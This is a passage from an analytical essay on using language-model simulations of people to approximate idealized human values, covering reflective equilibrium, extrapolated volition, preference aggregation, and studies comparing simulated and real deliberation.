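Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out a detailed plan in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). The plan imitates the "mini-public", a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months, but AI systems face millions of value-laden questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.

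Under Leike's plan, researchers would collect such questions and pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants supplying facts. They would record the discussions and train a language model to imitate each participant, given a description of that person's background. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would then discuss new questions, and a vote or some other rule would turn each discussion into an answer. A chatbot user who objected to a reply could press a button to have a simulated mini-public consider it. Leike meant this to approximate democratic decisions cheaply, not to replace them.

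Leike doesn't rely on demographic traits to describe people, because people who share them often disagree. Participants would instead write a page or two about the experiences, political leanings and moral convictions that shape their views. Leike still lists stereotyping as a drawback, and the studies of simulated publics and philosophers show that it persists in models newer than those of 2023. Another drawback is that simulated participants may not learn and change their minds during a discussion as real people do.

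The plan is to represent the values people hold now. If those values change, Leike would record new discussions rather than have the simulated people work out the change for themselves. In the long run, Leike would like simulated people to be better informed and smarter than the originals but to have the same values. That is difficult because education tends to change real people's values too.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Utility Engineering*. They simulated citizens using profiles drawn from US census data and collected each one's preferences between pairs of outcomes, such as a national carbon tax or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then trained a small Llama model to reproduce these preferences, which raised its agreement with the majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%.

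That figure measures agreement with simulated citizens, so it doesn't show that the trained model came closer to what real Americans want. Mazeika and colleagues call the group a citizens' assembly and cite research on deliberative democracy, but they describe only two steps, sampling the profiles and collecting the preferences. Without a discussion, the result is closer to an opinion poll than to reflection.

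In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) asked what it takes to stand in for a particular person. They used data from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom, who each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained other models on the participants' writing to take an absent person's place, and concluded that this was feasible.

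By their definition, a good representative leads the procedure to outcomes that are, on average, worth as much to the participants as the outcomes the real person would have produced. It doesn't have to copy the person exactly, so differences in style don't matter if they don't affect the outcome.

This definition makes the quality of a representative depend on the procedure. If the procedure only counts votes on a policy, a representative who always votes as the person would is perfect, even if it has none of the person's reasons. If a mediator asks for objections and rewrites the policy, the representative has to raise the objections the person would raise. Reflection is even more demanding, because it may involve new facts, requests for reasons and contradictions the person hadn't noticed. A simulation could therefore be good enough to forecast an election but still be a poor substitute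 for someone thinking through their values.

### Considered judgments

Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of moral reflection in philosophy. Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in the 1950s for rules of logic. We amend a rule if it permits an inference that we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule that we refuse to amend. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), with moral principles in place of rules and judgments about particular matters in place of inferences.

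The American from the opening section opposes abortion and the death penalty and wants a generous welfare state, all because she thinks every human life deserves protection. Suppose she also thinks that a doctor should have helped her dying friend to end his life when he asked. This judgment conflicts with her principle. She could give up the judgment or narrow the principle so that it only forbids killing people who want to live. But a fetus has no wish to live or die, so the narrower principle would not explain why she opposes abortion. She would then have to find another reason to oppose it or reconsider her view. She keeps revising her principles and judgments until they fit together, and neither automatically takes priority.

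Rawls started this process from "considered judgments", setting aside those that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. In a 1951 article, he had also required that a judgment be stable and that the person not reach it by consciously applying a principle. The last condition matters because the judgments are supposed to test the principles. If someone opposes a policy only because it conflicts with a principle she holds, her opposition can't count as separate support for that principle.

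Survey answers don't go through any such filter. They include guesses, non-attitudes and positions people take from their party. Rawls would have excluded many of these, but he wouldn't have excluded two confident judgments just because they conflicted.

Some philosophers reject Rawls's filter. David Lewis started from all of a person's opinions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, also argue that there is no need to select judgments in advance. In the case of the dying friend, the filter might remove the woman's judgment because she may have formed it at his bedside, in great distress. Her distress may have distorted her thinking, or it may have made her notice something about suffering that her principle overlooked. Without a filter, she can include the judgment at the start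 and decide later whether it fits with her other beliefs.

A person's original judgments can still matter after reflection has begun. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of the method that alternately adjusts a person's theory and commitments. The model rates each combination by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the original ones. If being systematic counts for a lot, the woman will probably drop the exception for her friend, but if faithfulness counts for more, she may keep it and accept a more complicated principle.

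### Extrapolated volition

Leike presented simulated deliberation as a step toward a more ambitious idea from the early days of AI safety. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

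Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky described three ways an extrapolation can become less trustworthy. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.

A person can have conflicting opinions today without having muddled extrapolated wishes. If the woman would settle her views on assisted dying after learning more about it, her extrapolated wishes on the subject may contain no muddle. But if a ban would horrify her once it made patients suffer, and legalization would horrify her just as much once patients began to die, her wishes are muddled however much she knows.

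Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to tidy up this kind of contradiction. It would give muddled wishes less weight, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. When spread and muddle became too great, the AI would leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific future.

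Reflection on a person's values needs much more information than a set of their opinions. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a complete record of Fred's brain state or an approximate model of his mind. Fred might sincerely believe that he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, and a survey would record only that reason. The AI could discover that his actual motive is hatred, which Fred thinks never justifies killing.

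The essay only sketches a method. Yudkowsky called its three measures ad hoc, and he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page. The essay is still useful here because it distinguishes a person who is hard to predict from one whose wishes contradict each other.

### Weighing conflicting preferences

Another approach from AI safety research starts with "partial preferences", in which a person compares two imagined situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are "I'd rather be rich than poor" and "I don't want to walk down that alley in case someone robs me." These preferences exist in people's mental pictures of particular situations, and the preferences may conflict with one another.

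The approach examines people's thinking because an observer can't infer what they want from their behavior alone. If someone votes for a candidate who then cuts her benefits, she may care about something else more than the money, or she may have misunderstood the candidate's plans. To infer what she wants from her vote, the observer must also assume something about which of her choices are mistakes.

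A researcher would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that change the person's state of mind as little as possible. Each preference would get a weight based on how strongly the person holds it, and preferences about situations far outside ordinary experience would get less weight. An algorithm would then extend the preferences to new situations and add them up. The person's wishes about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights. But a mild wish to be consistent wouldn't have to override a strong attachment to a friend.

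The woman's views on assisted dying show how adding up preferences deals with a conflict. Suppose she gives protecting life a weight of 0.6 and respecting dying people's wishes a weight of 0.4. The table gives invented scores for how well three policies satisfy each preference.

| Policy on assisted dying | Protecting life | Respecting dying people's wishes | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
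| Allow it for terminally ill patients if two doctors agree | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Allow it for any adult | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The compromise has the highest total. With these scores it would win for any weight on protecting life between about 0.27 and 0.78, so choosing it wouldn't require knowing her exact priorities. But if someone treated her weaker preference as an error and deleted it, the ban would win with a score of 1. Leaving out a preference can therefore do more damage than getting its weight somewhat wrong.

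The calculation assumes that protecting life and respecting someone's wishes can be measured on one scale, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit exists for comparing them. It also argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people. A record that the woman prefers one policy to another doesn't include what she means by "protection", which she may need to think about when a new case comes up.

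### Is a conflict information or a mistake?

None of these approaches requires a person's attitudes to be consistent at the start. Under all of them, reflection should also correct attitudes that rest on factual mistakes. If the woman learned that her friend's illness had been treatable, she might change her mind about his request, and nobody would regard her earlier view as a deep part of her values.

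The approaches differ in how they treat conflicts between a person's values that remain after the person has the facts. When partial preferences are added together, both sides of a conflict show what the person cares about, and both affect the result. In reflective equilibrium, a conflict is a reason to revise something, though the discarded judgment is still useful if it led the person to a better principle. For Yudkowsky, a contradiction that remains after extrapolation is a reason to give the wish less influence and to be more cautious.

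Other methods treat inconsistency as noise. When Mazeika and colleagues measured language models' own preferences, they gave each outcome an average utility plus random variation. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would therefore appear to have a single ranking with some error.

That may be the right way to treat a careless answer. Someone whose preferences really are circular will pay to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with what she started with and less money. She would probably want to correct those preferences. But the woman's mixed feelings about assisted dying don't cause this kind of loss. They come from two concerns that she might endorse even after long reflection, and a method that treats one of them as noise would misrepresent her.

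These conflicts are within one person, so measuring constraint across a population can't reveal them. The woman's views on abortion and assisted dying are in tension, but someone with different reasons might give the same two answers without any conflict. To find such a conflict, a researcher has to know why the person holds each view.

### When the order of the arguments matters

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection. On this view, nothing outside that reflection determines the right answer, so it matters a great deal if equally good ways of reflecting lead to different answers.

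Suppose the woman is undecided about assisted dying and hears two equally strong arguments. A disabled man says that if it were legal, he would feel pressure to stop being a burden on his family. A patient describes months of pain that no drug relieved. The first argument counts as +1 and the second as −1, and a positive total means she supports a ban. Once she leans one way, she gives only half weight to arguments for the other side.

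If she hears the disabled man first, her total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and she supports a ban. If she hears the patient first, her total is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and she opposes a ban. She has heard the same arguments in both cases, so more information wouldn't remove the difference.

If she gave the counterargument full weight instead of half, the two arguments would cancel out and leave her undecided. But a person who gave up a conviction at every good counterargument would hardly have convictions, and no fact about the world determines how much resistance is reasonable, so we can't simply call the half weight a bias and remove it.

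If the woman has clear standards for how to reflect, we could use those. But she may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about assisted dying. We could instead use the standards she would endorse after reflecting, but to identify those we'd first have to decide how she should reflect. At some point she, or whoever designs the procedure, has to make a choice that the facts don't determine.

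Some results are still better than others. Both versions of the woman would refuse to let doctors kill patients who want to live. If many reasonable procedures lead to the same conclusion, she has good reason to take it seriously, even if they lead to different conclusions about much else. Simulated people would be useful here, because researchers could run the same reflection hundreds of times with the arguments in different orders and see which conclusions recur. This would be informative only if the simulated woman responded to the arguments as the real one would.

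### Preferences that people construct when asked

A more basic difficulty is that a person may have no settled attitude to start from. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in the early 1970s that people's preferences between two gambles can depend on how a researcher asks about them. For example, one gamble might offer a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the likely win from such a pair but demand a higher price to sell the long shot.

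If people looked up a ranking in their minds, both methods should reveal the same one. A common explanation for the difference is that people think about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent.

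Someone who constructs a preference may draw on values she cares about deeply, whereas someone with a non-attitude has little behind the answer. Zaller and Feldman similarly describe people as answering from a mix of considerations. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since even philosophers' answers to trolley problems depended on the order of the questions.

Some attitudes are more stable. Many people would condemn torture however a researcher phrased the question, and even the least informed of Freeder and colleagues' respondents had fairly stable views on abortion. The difficulty is greatest for unfamiliar questions, which proposals for idealized values most need to answer. For example, hardly anyone already has an opinion about how an AI system should divide the benefits of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

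For such questions, a simulation can't copy the woman's answer because she doesn't have one. It would have to copy what she would use to form one, including her memories, the concerns she recognizes as her own and the kinds of argument that persuade her. A long interview captures more of this than a list of survey answers, but the interviewer's questions may also create some of the preferences they are meant to record. An accurate simulation should therefore sometimes reply that she hasn't made up her mind, and be able to explain what attracts her to each answer.

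## Does starting from a too-consistent simulation change where reflection ends?

A simulation that copies someone's party better than it copies the person could still be a good enough starting point, if careful reflection would bring both to the same conclusions. The argument that it wouldn't goes like this:

1. Where a person's reflection should end depends partly on the attitudes that person starts with.
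2. A simulator often replaces a person's departures from the party line with the party line.
3. Later reflection can't recover an attitude that nobody entered.
4. So reflection that starts from a simulated person can end in values the real person wouldn't reach.

Professional philosophers still disagree in many ways, so it is hard to support from experience the claim that everyone who reflects well enough ends up with the same values. If the claim were true, it would be a reason to reject the first premise, and there would be no need to simulate anyone in particular.

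The evidence for the second premise is good for simulators given only a person's traits, party and ideology, and weaker for those given a long interview with the person.

The third premise is the weakest, because reflection brings in new facts and arguments that may supply what was missing. For example, a simulation of the woman who thinks a doctor should have helped her dying friend, with no information about the friend, might still come to doubt a ban on assisted dying after hearing a patient describe unrelieved pain. But every simulated person with her profile would hear the same testimony, and it would probably move them all in much the same way, including those whose real counterparts never doubted the ban. Reflection can therefore restore a missing consideration without showing which real people already held it or how much it mattered to them.

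### Three attitudes and a pull toward consistency

A small model makes the argument more exact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

A Republican has attitudes on taxes, immigration and guns. Each attitude is +1 if it matches her party's usual position and −1 if it doesn't. She starts with inputs of 2, 1 and −2, so she strongly favors low taxes, mildly favors tighter immigration rules, and strongly favors stricter gun laws. Reflection settles on whichever combination of attitudes a₁, a₂ and a₃ gives the highest value of

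total = 2a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ + c(a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃)

The first three terms raise the total when her attitudes stay close to where they began. The last term raises it when her attitudes match one another, and c sets the strength of that effect. A simulator given only her party might enter 2, 1 and 2 instead. The table shows the totals for four of the eight combinations, since the other four never have the highest total.

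| Final attitudes (taxes, immigration, guns) | Her real inputs (2, 1, −2) | Template inputs (2, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1 + 3c | 5 + 3c |
| +1, +1, −1 | 5 − c | 1 − c |
| +1, −1, −1 | 3 − c | −1 − c |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 + 3c | −5 + 3c |

With her real inputs, she keeps her dissent on guns as long as 5 − c is larger than 1 + 3c, which is true when c is below 1. Above 1, she gives it up and agrees with her party on everything. With the template inputs, she ends up agreeing with her party on everything whether the pull toward consistency is weak, strong or absent. So the two starting points lead to different final views unless the pull is strong.

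The starting point can still matter even when the pull is strong. Suppose guns matter more to her, and her third input is −4. She keeps the mixed combination until c reaches 1.5. Beyond that, she changes her mind about taxes and immigration to fit her view on guns, and so becomes consistent in the other direction. Starting from the template still leads to full agreement with the party, so the two starting points never lead to the same result.

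The formula also assumes that being consistent means agreeing with the party, which may not be true for her. She may want both stricter gun laws and tighter immigration rules because she thinks the state should keep families safe. By that reasoning, the two attitudes fit together when one is +1 and the other is −1, so the sign of a₂a₃ should be reversed. Her real combination then scores 5 + c and full agreement with the party scores 1 + c, so she keeps her dissent however strong the pull toward consistency is.

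### Would reflection have removed the inconsistency anyway?

Reflection can revise any attitude it starts from, so a defender of simulation could say that the template only skips ahead to the attitudes the person would have reached by reflecting. In the illustration, this means claiming that c is large and pulls toward the party line.

When people change one opinion, their other opinions hardly move. Coppock and Green had people read one of four real opinion articles, on transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street, all of which criticized wasteful or intrusive government. They ran the experiment on two samples of ordinary Americans and on 2,181 political staffers, journalists and other elites. The articles moved opinions on their own subject by an average of 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample. The average effect on the other three subjects was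 1.4% as large, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. The effects didn't clearly spread among the elites either, even though their opinions are more closely connected.

In the illustration, switching one attitude from −1 to +1 adds 2c to the input for each of the others, so a spillover this small suggests a small c. But reading an article isn't reflection, and nobody asked these readers to look for connections. Another of Coppock and Green's experiments suggests that people express more consistent views when someone criticizes them for inconsistency, so some of the pull toward consistency may come from other people.

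Asking people to think harder about their views doesn't seem to make those views much more consistent or stable. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, asked thousands of people in the United Kingdom about current issues such as the minimum wage and transgender rights. A random half first had to write down as many reasons for their view as they could. They typically spent 69 seconds on each issue before answering, compared with 6 seconds for the others. Giving reasons raised the average correlation between issues by 0.09 in the first sample, but by only 0.005 in the second. The increase also didn't appear where Blumenau expected, between issues that might share a justification, such as the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts. Giving reasons didn't change how stable people's views were over about four months.

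Answering a questionnaire alone for a minute involves much less reflection than philosophers have in mind. Organized discussion comes closer, and several studies have measured how it changes people's beliefs. Gastil and Dillard (1999), in *Increasing Political Sophistication Through Public Deliberation*, combined results from forums on seven political issues. Participants' beliefs became better integrated but also more differentiated, meaning roughly that people drew more connections and more distinctions. Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, compared the associations between attitudes before and after five British deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced information, takes part in a few days of discussion, and answers the survey again. Blumenau cites both studies as evidence that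 discussion with other people increases constraint.

So deliberation probably does make people's beliefs somewhat more connected. It doesn't follow that it moves them toward a party.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, distinguished agreement about what to do from agreement about what the choice is about. For example, coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between, so the three can be ordered coal, gas, wind. A person's ranking fits this order unless it puts gas last, as in coal first, wind second and gas third. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single order.

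Across thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls, that share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues the public had hardly discussed, such as how Texas utilities should generate power, and didn't rise overall on three prominent ones, such as the future of the British monarchy. The increase averaged 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests people weren't only copying a politician's ranking. Agreement about which option was best fell slightly on average and increased on only four of the issues.

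This kind of order differs from constraint. List and colleagues compared how people ranked the options within one issue, so their result doesn't show that anyone's view on energy became a better predictor of their view on taxes. The shared dimension also needn't be partisan. Two people can belong to the same party and agree that energy policy is a trade-off between cost and pollution, yet want opposite policies.

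The evidence on parties suggests that deliberation moves opinions away from the template. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters to deliberate about issues including immigration, health care and taxes. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) analyzed data from this event and three later American deliberative polls. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points, and the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13. If two equal parties had started 3 points apart with a standard deviation of 3, those changes would lower the party share of variance from 25% to 22%. The drop is modest, but simulators err in the opposite direction by making the party share too large.

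The format seems to matter as well. Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans chat with a language model about either the same proposals or, in a control group, travel. Average opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the deliberative polls, but the gap between the parties didn't narrow. These conversations lasted about ten minutes, so they aren't directly comparable to a weekend of discussion.

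Results also vary by subject. Smets and Isernia found that participants in EuroPolis, a European deliberative poll, developed more complex and nuanced beliefs on some issues but not on immigration. No deliberative poll shows where full reflection would end. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the views people would hold after unlimited information and reflection their "full-consideration" attitudes, and discuss the worry that group dynamics can move people away from them. The polls do show that people can think about an issue for days, become better informed, and end up with views that match their party's standard positions less closely than before.

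### Noise, and averages over many people

Some apparent dissent is just noise. If the Republican misread the question about guns, the template might be closer to her real view than her survey answer is. But the sensible way to correct for noise is to shrink a departure from the expected answer, and the template goes much further.

In Lauderdale and colleagues' figures, about 48% of the variation in Americans' opinions that ideology didn't explain was lasting, which is a rough guide to how much of her departure to keep. If her ideology predicts an input of 0.5 on guns and her answer implies −2, the departure is 2.5, and keeping 48% of it leaves her at about −0.7. She still dissents, but weakly, and in the illustration she keeps her dissent if c is below 0.35. A second interview would help, because a departure that shows up twice is less likely to be noise.

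Replacing a non-attitude with a firm opinion makes a simulated person harder to persuade than the real one. If a woman has no view on guns, her input should be 0, but the template makes it 2. If nothing else happens, the real woman and the simulated one both end up agreeing with the party at any positive c. But if reflection then produces an argument for stricter gun laws with a strength of −1, the real woman accepts it as long as c is below 0.5, while the simulated one ignores it.

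Another reply is that mistakes about individuals may not matter if they cancel across a population. They cancel only when the parties have about as many dissenters as each other, and there is no particular reason to expect that. In the two-party example they do cancel, and giving everyone their party's majority answer leaves the overall result at 50%. But if 60% of one party and 10% of the other support a policy, real support is 35%, while simulated support is 50%.

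Political scientists have similarly debated whether uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) argue that they do not, citing research showing that information changes aggregate as well as individual preferences. In any case, cancellation could help only with decisions about a whole public, because an AI system meant to act on one woman's idealized values has no one else's errors to offset its mistakes about her.

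### How simulated people respond to balanced arguments

A simulation's answers also have to change the way the person's would. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this by comparing participants in America in One Room with simulated versions of them. They built 526 personas from 13 traits each, including party, age, education, income and marital status. Each persona answered a question, then answered it again in response to a new prompt that included balanced briefing material but none of the persona's earlier answers.

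GPT-5.1 simulated all 526 people on 72 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated the same people on 20 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 simulated 100 of them on those 20 questions. All of these models are now at least a generation old, and the researchers ran them without extended reasoning.

The most striking results came from five statements about "those people", a phrase participants understood to mean their political opponents. The table shows average agreement before and after, on a scale from 0 to 10.

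| Statement about "those people" | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| They believe things that aren't true | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |
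| They look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |

Wali and Tayyab averaged the changes over all five statements and sorted the models into three kinds of failure. Real participants became less hostile, with an average change of −0.21. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction (+0.50) for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Gemini (−1.36), Claude (−1.04) and Llama (−1.42) overshot, moving five to seven times as far as real participants by the researchers' count. DeepSeek barely moved (+0.02), and 97% of its answers on these statements changed by less than one point, compared with about a quarter of real people's.

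The overshoot is smaller than that, because one of the five statements is a compliment. Real participants agreed with it more after deliberating, and the average counts their growing charity as growing hostility. Once that item is reversed, the human change is −0.62 and Gemini's is −1.31, so Gemini overshot by a factor of about two. GPT-5.1's reversal survives the correction, at +0.53. (Claude's and Llama's overshoots are probably smaller too, but the paper doesn't give their results for each statement.)

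Much of the movement was also unrelated to the arguments. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas both became 0.75 points less hostile. Compared with these articles, the political briefing made GPT-5.1's personas 1.25 points more hostile and Gemini's 0.61 points less hostile.

The wording of the statements also mattered a lot. When they named the opposing party instead of saying "those people", GPT-5.1's reversal shrank to +0.24 and Gemini's change to −0.34. When they named the persona's own party, both changes switched direction, with GPT-5.1 becoming less critical (−1.09) and Gemini more critical (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem "self-sycophancy", meaning a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. The experiments with wording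 and irrelevant text fit that account, but they would also fit a model that is very sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people less often on policy questions (12 of 47) than on statements about opponents (four of five). Attempts to correct the simulations had mixed results. Letting personas read one another's responses cut GPT-5.1's reversals from four statements to one, but made Gemini's overshoot almost three times as large.

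The averages in the table also show that a model can change in the wrong direction and still end up closer to real people than one that changes in the right direction. GPT-5.1 changed in the wrong direction, but its average on a statement went from 1.57 points away from the human average before the briefing to 1.15 afterwards. Gemini changed in the right direction and started much closer, at 0.74, but finished further away, at 1.43. So a simulation that starts out more accurate can still end up less accurate if the simulated reflection goes wrong.

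The comparison isn't quite fair to the models because the personas only read, while real participants questioned experts and talked with people from the other party. Meeting people from the other party may have done more to soften attitudes than any briefing.

Simulated people may also change their views too easily once they see what others think. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 downloadable models play 341 real people who had rated statements about immigration and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and then had a chance to change their own. In 11 of the 12 models, the simulated people shifted toward the others more consistently than the real people did, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. So if simulated people reflect in groups, even dissent that a researcher has carefully entered may not last.

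### Starting from the real person's answers

If the problem is the starting point, a researcher could interview the real person first. Park and colleagues' interviews made simulations of individuals much more accurate, which considerably weakens the second premise for anyone who can afford to conduct interviews. It is still uncertain whether a simulated person can reflect from a given starting point at all.

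A direct test would run a full reflection procedure twice, once starting from a person's real attitudes and once from a simulated version of those attitudes, and compare both results with the views the person ends up with. No published study appears to have done this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it used group discussion rather than individual reflection.

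In one experiment, groups of six simulated South Koreans discussed a policy question for three rounds. Some groups contained only supporters of one position, some only supporters of the other, and some three of each. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended up close together, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. On five of the seven questions, however, real public opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended, so their convergence did not mean that reflection had overcome a bad starting point. In five of the six models, simulated people finished in nearly the same place when they "discussed" the question alone, seeing only their own earlier remarks, so talking to each other did not cause most of the change. They seem to have been drifting toward the model's own default answer.

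The drift stopped when the prompt reminded each simulated person of their starting position. With GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, about half of the simulated people changed sides without a reminder, but almost none did when the prompt included a single line stating their position. The starting position therefore had very little influence unless the prompt stated it, in which case its influence was nearly total. Neither result resembles a person weighing their initial view against what they hear.

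Jang and colleagues then simulated a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 simulated people using real respondents' survey records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. In one version, the simulated people formed their own opinions. In another, the prompt also gave the respondent's real first answer. The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

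| Respondents | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% |
| Simulated people, own opinions (range of six models) | 29% to 89% | 31% to 49% |
| Simulated people, given the real first answers (range of six models) | Not applicable | 43% to 54% |

Starting from real answers reduced the average final error from 17.7 percentage points to 8.2. This is the best available evidence that the starting point matters, but it is weak evidence about reflection. The researchers attribute the improvement mostly to simulated people taking the side they were told to take. Every simulated deliberation also had a larger error than simply leaving the real panel's first answers unchanged, which would have missed the final result by only about 2 points.

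The poll also had only one yes-or-no question, and the organizers didn't release individual answers from the later rounds. So it can't show whether someone who disagreed with her party on one issue and agreed with it on others would have kept that combination after thinking it over.
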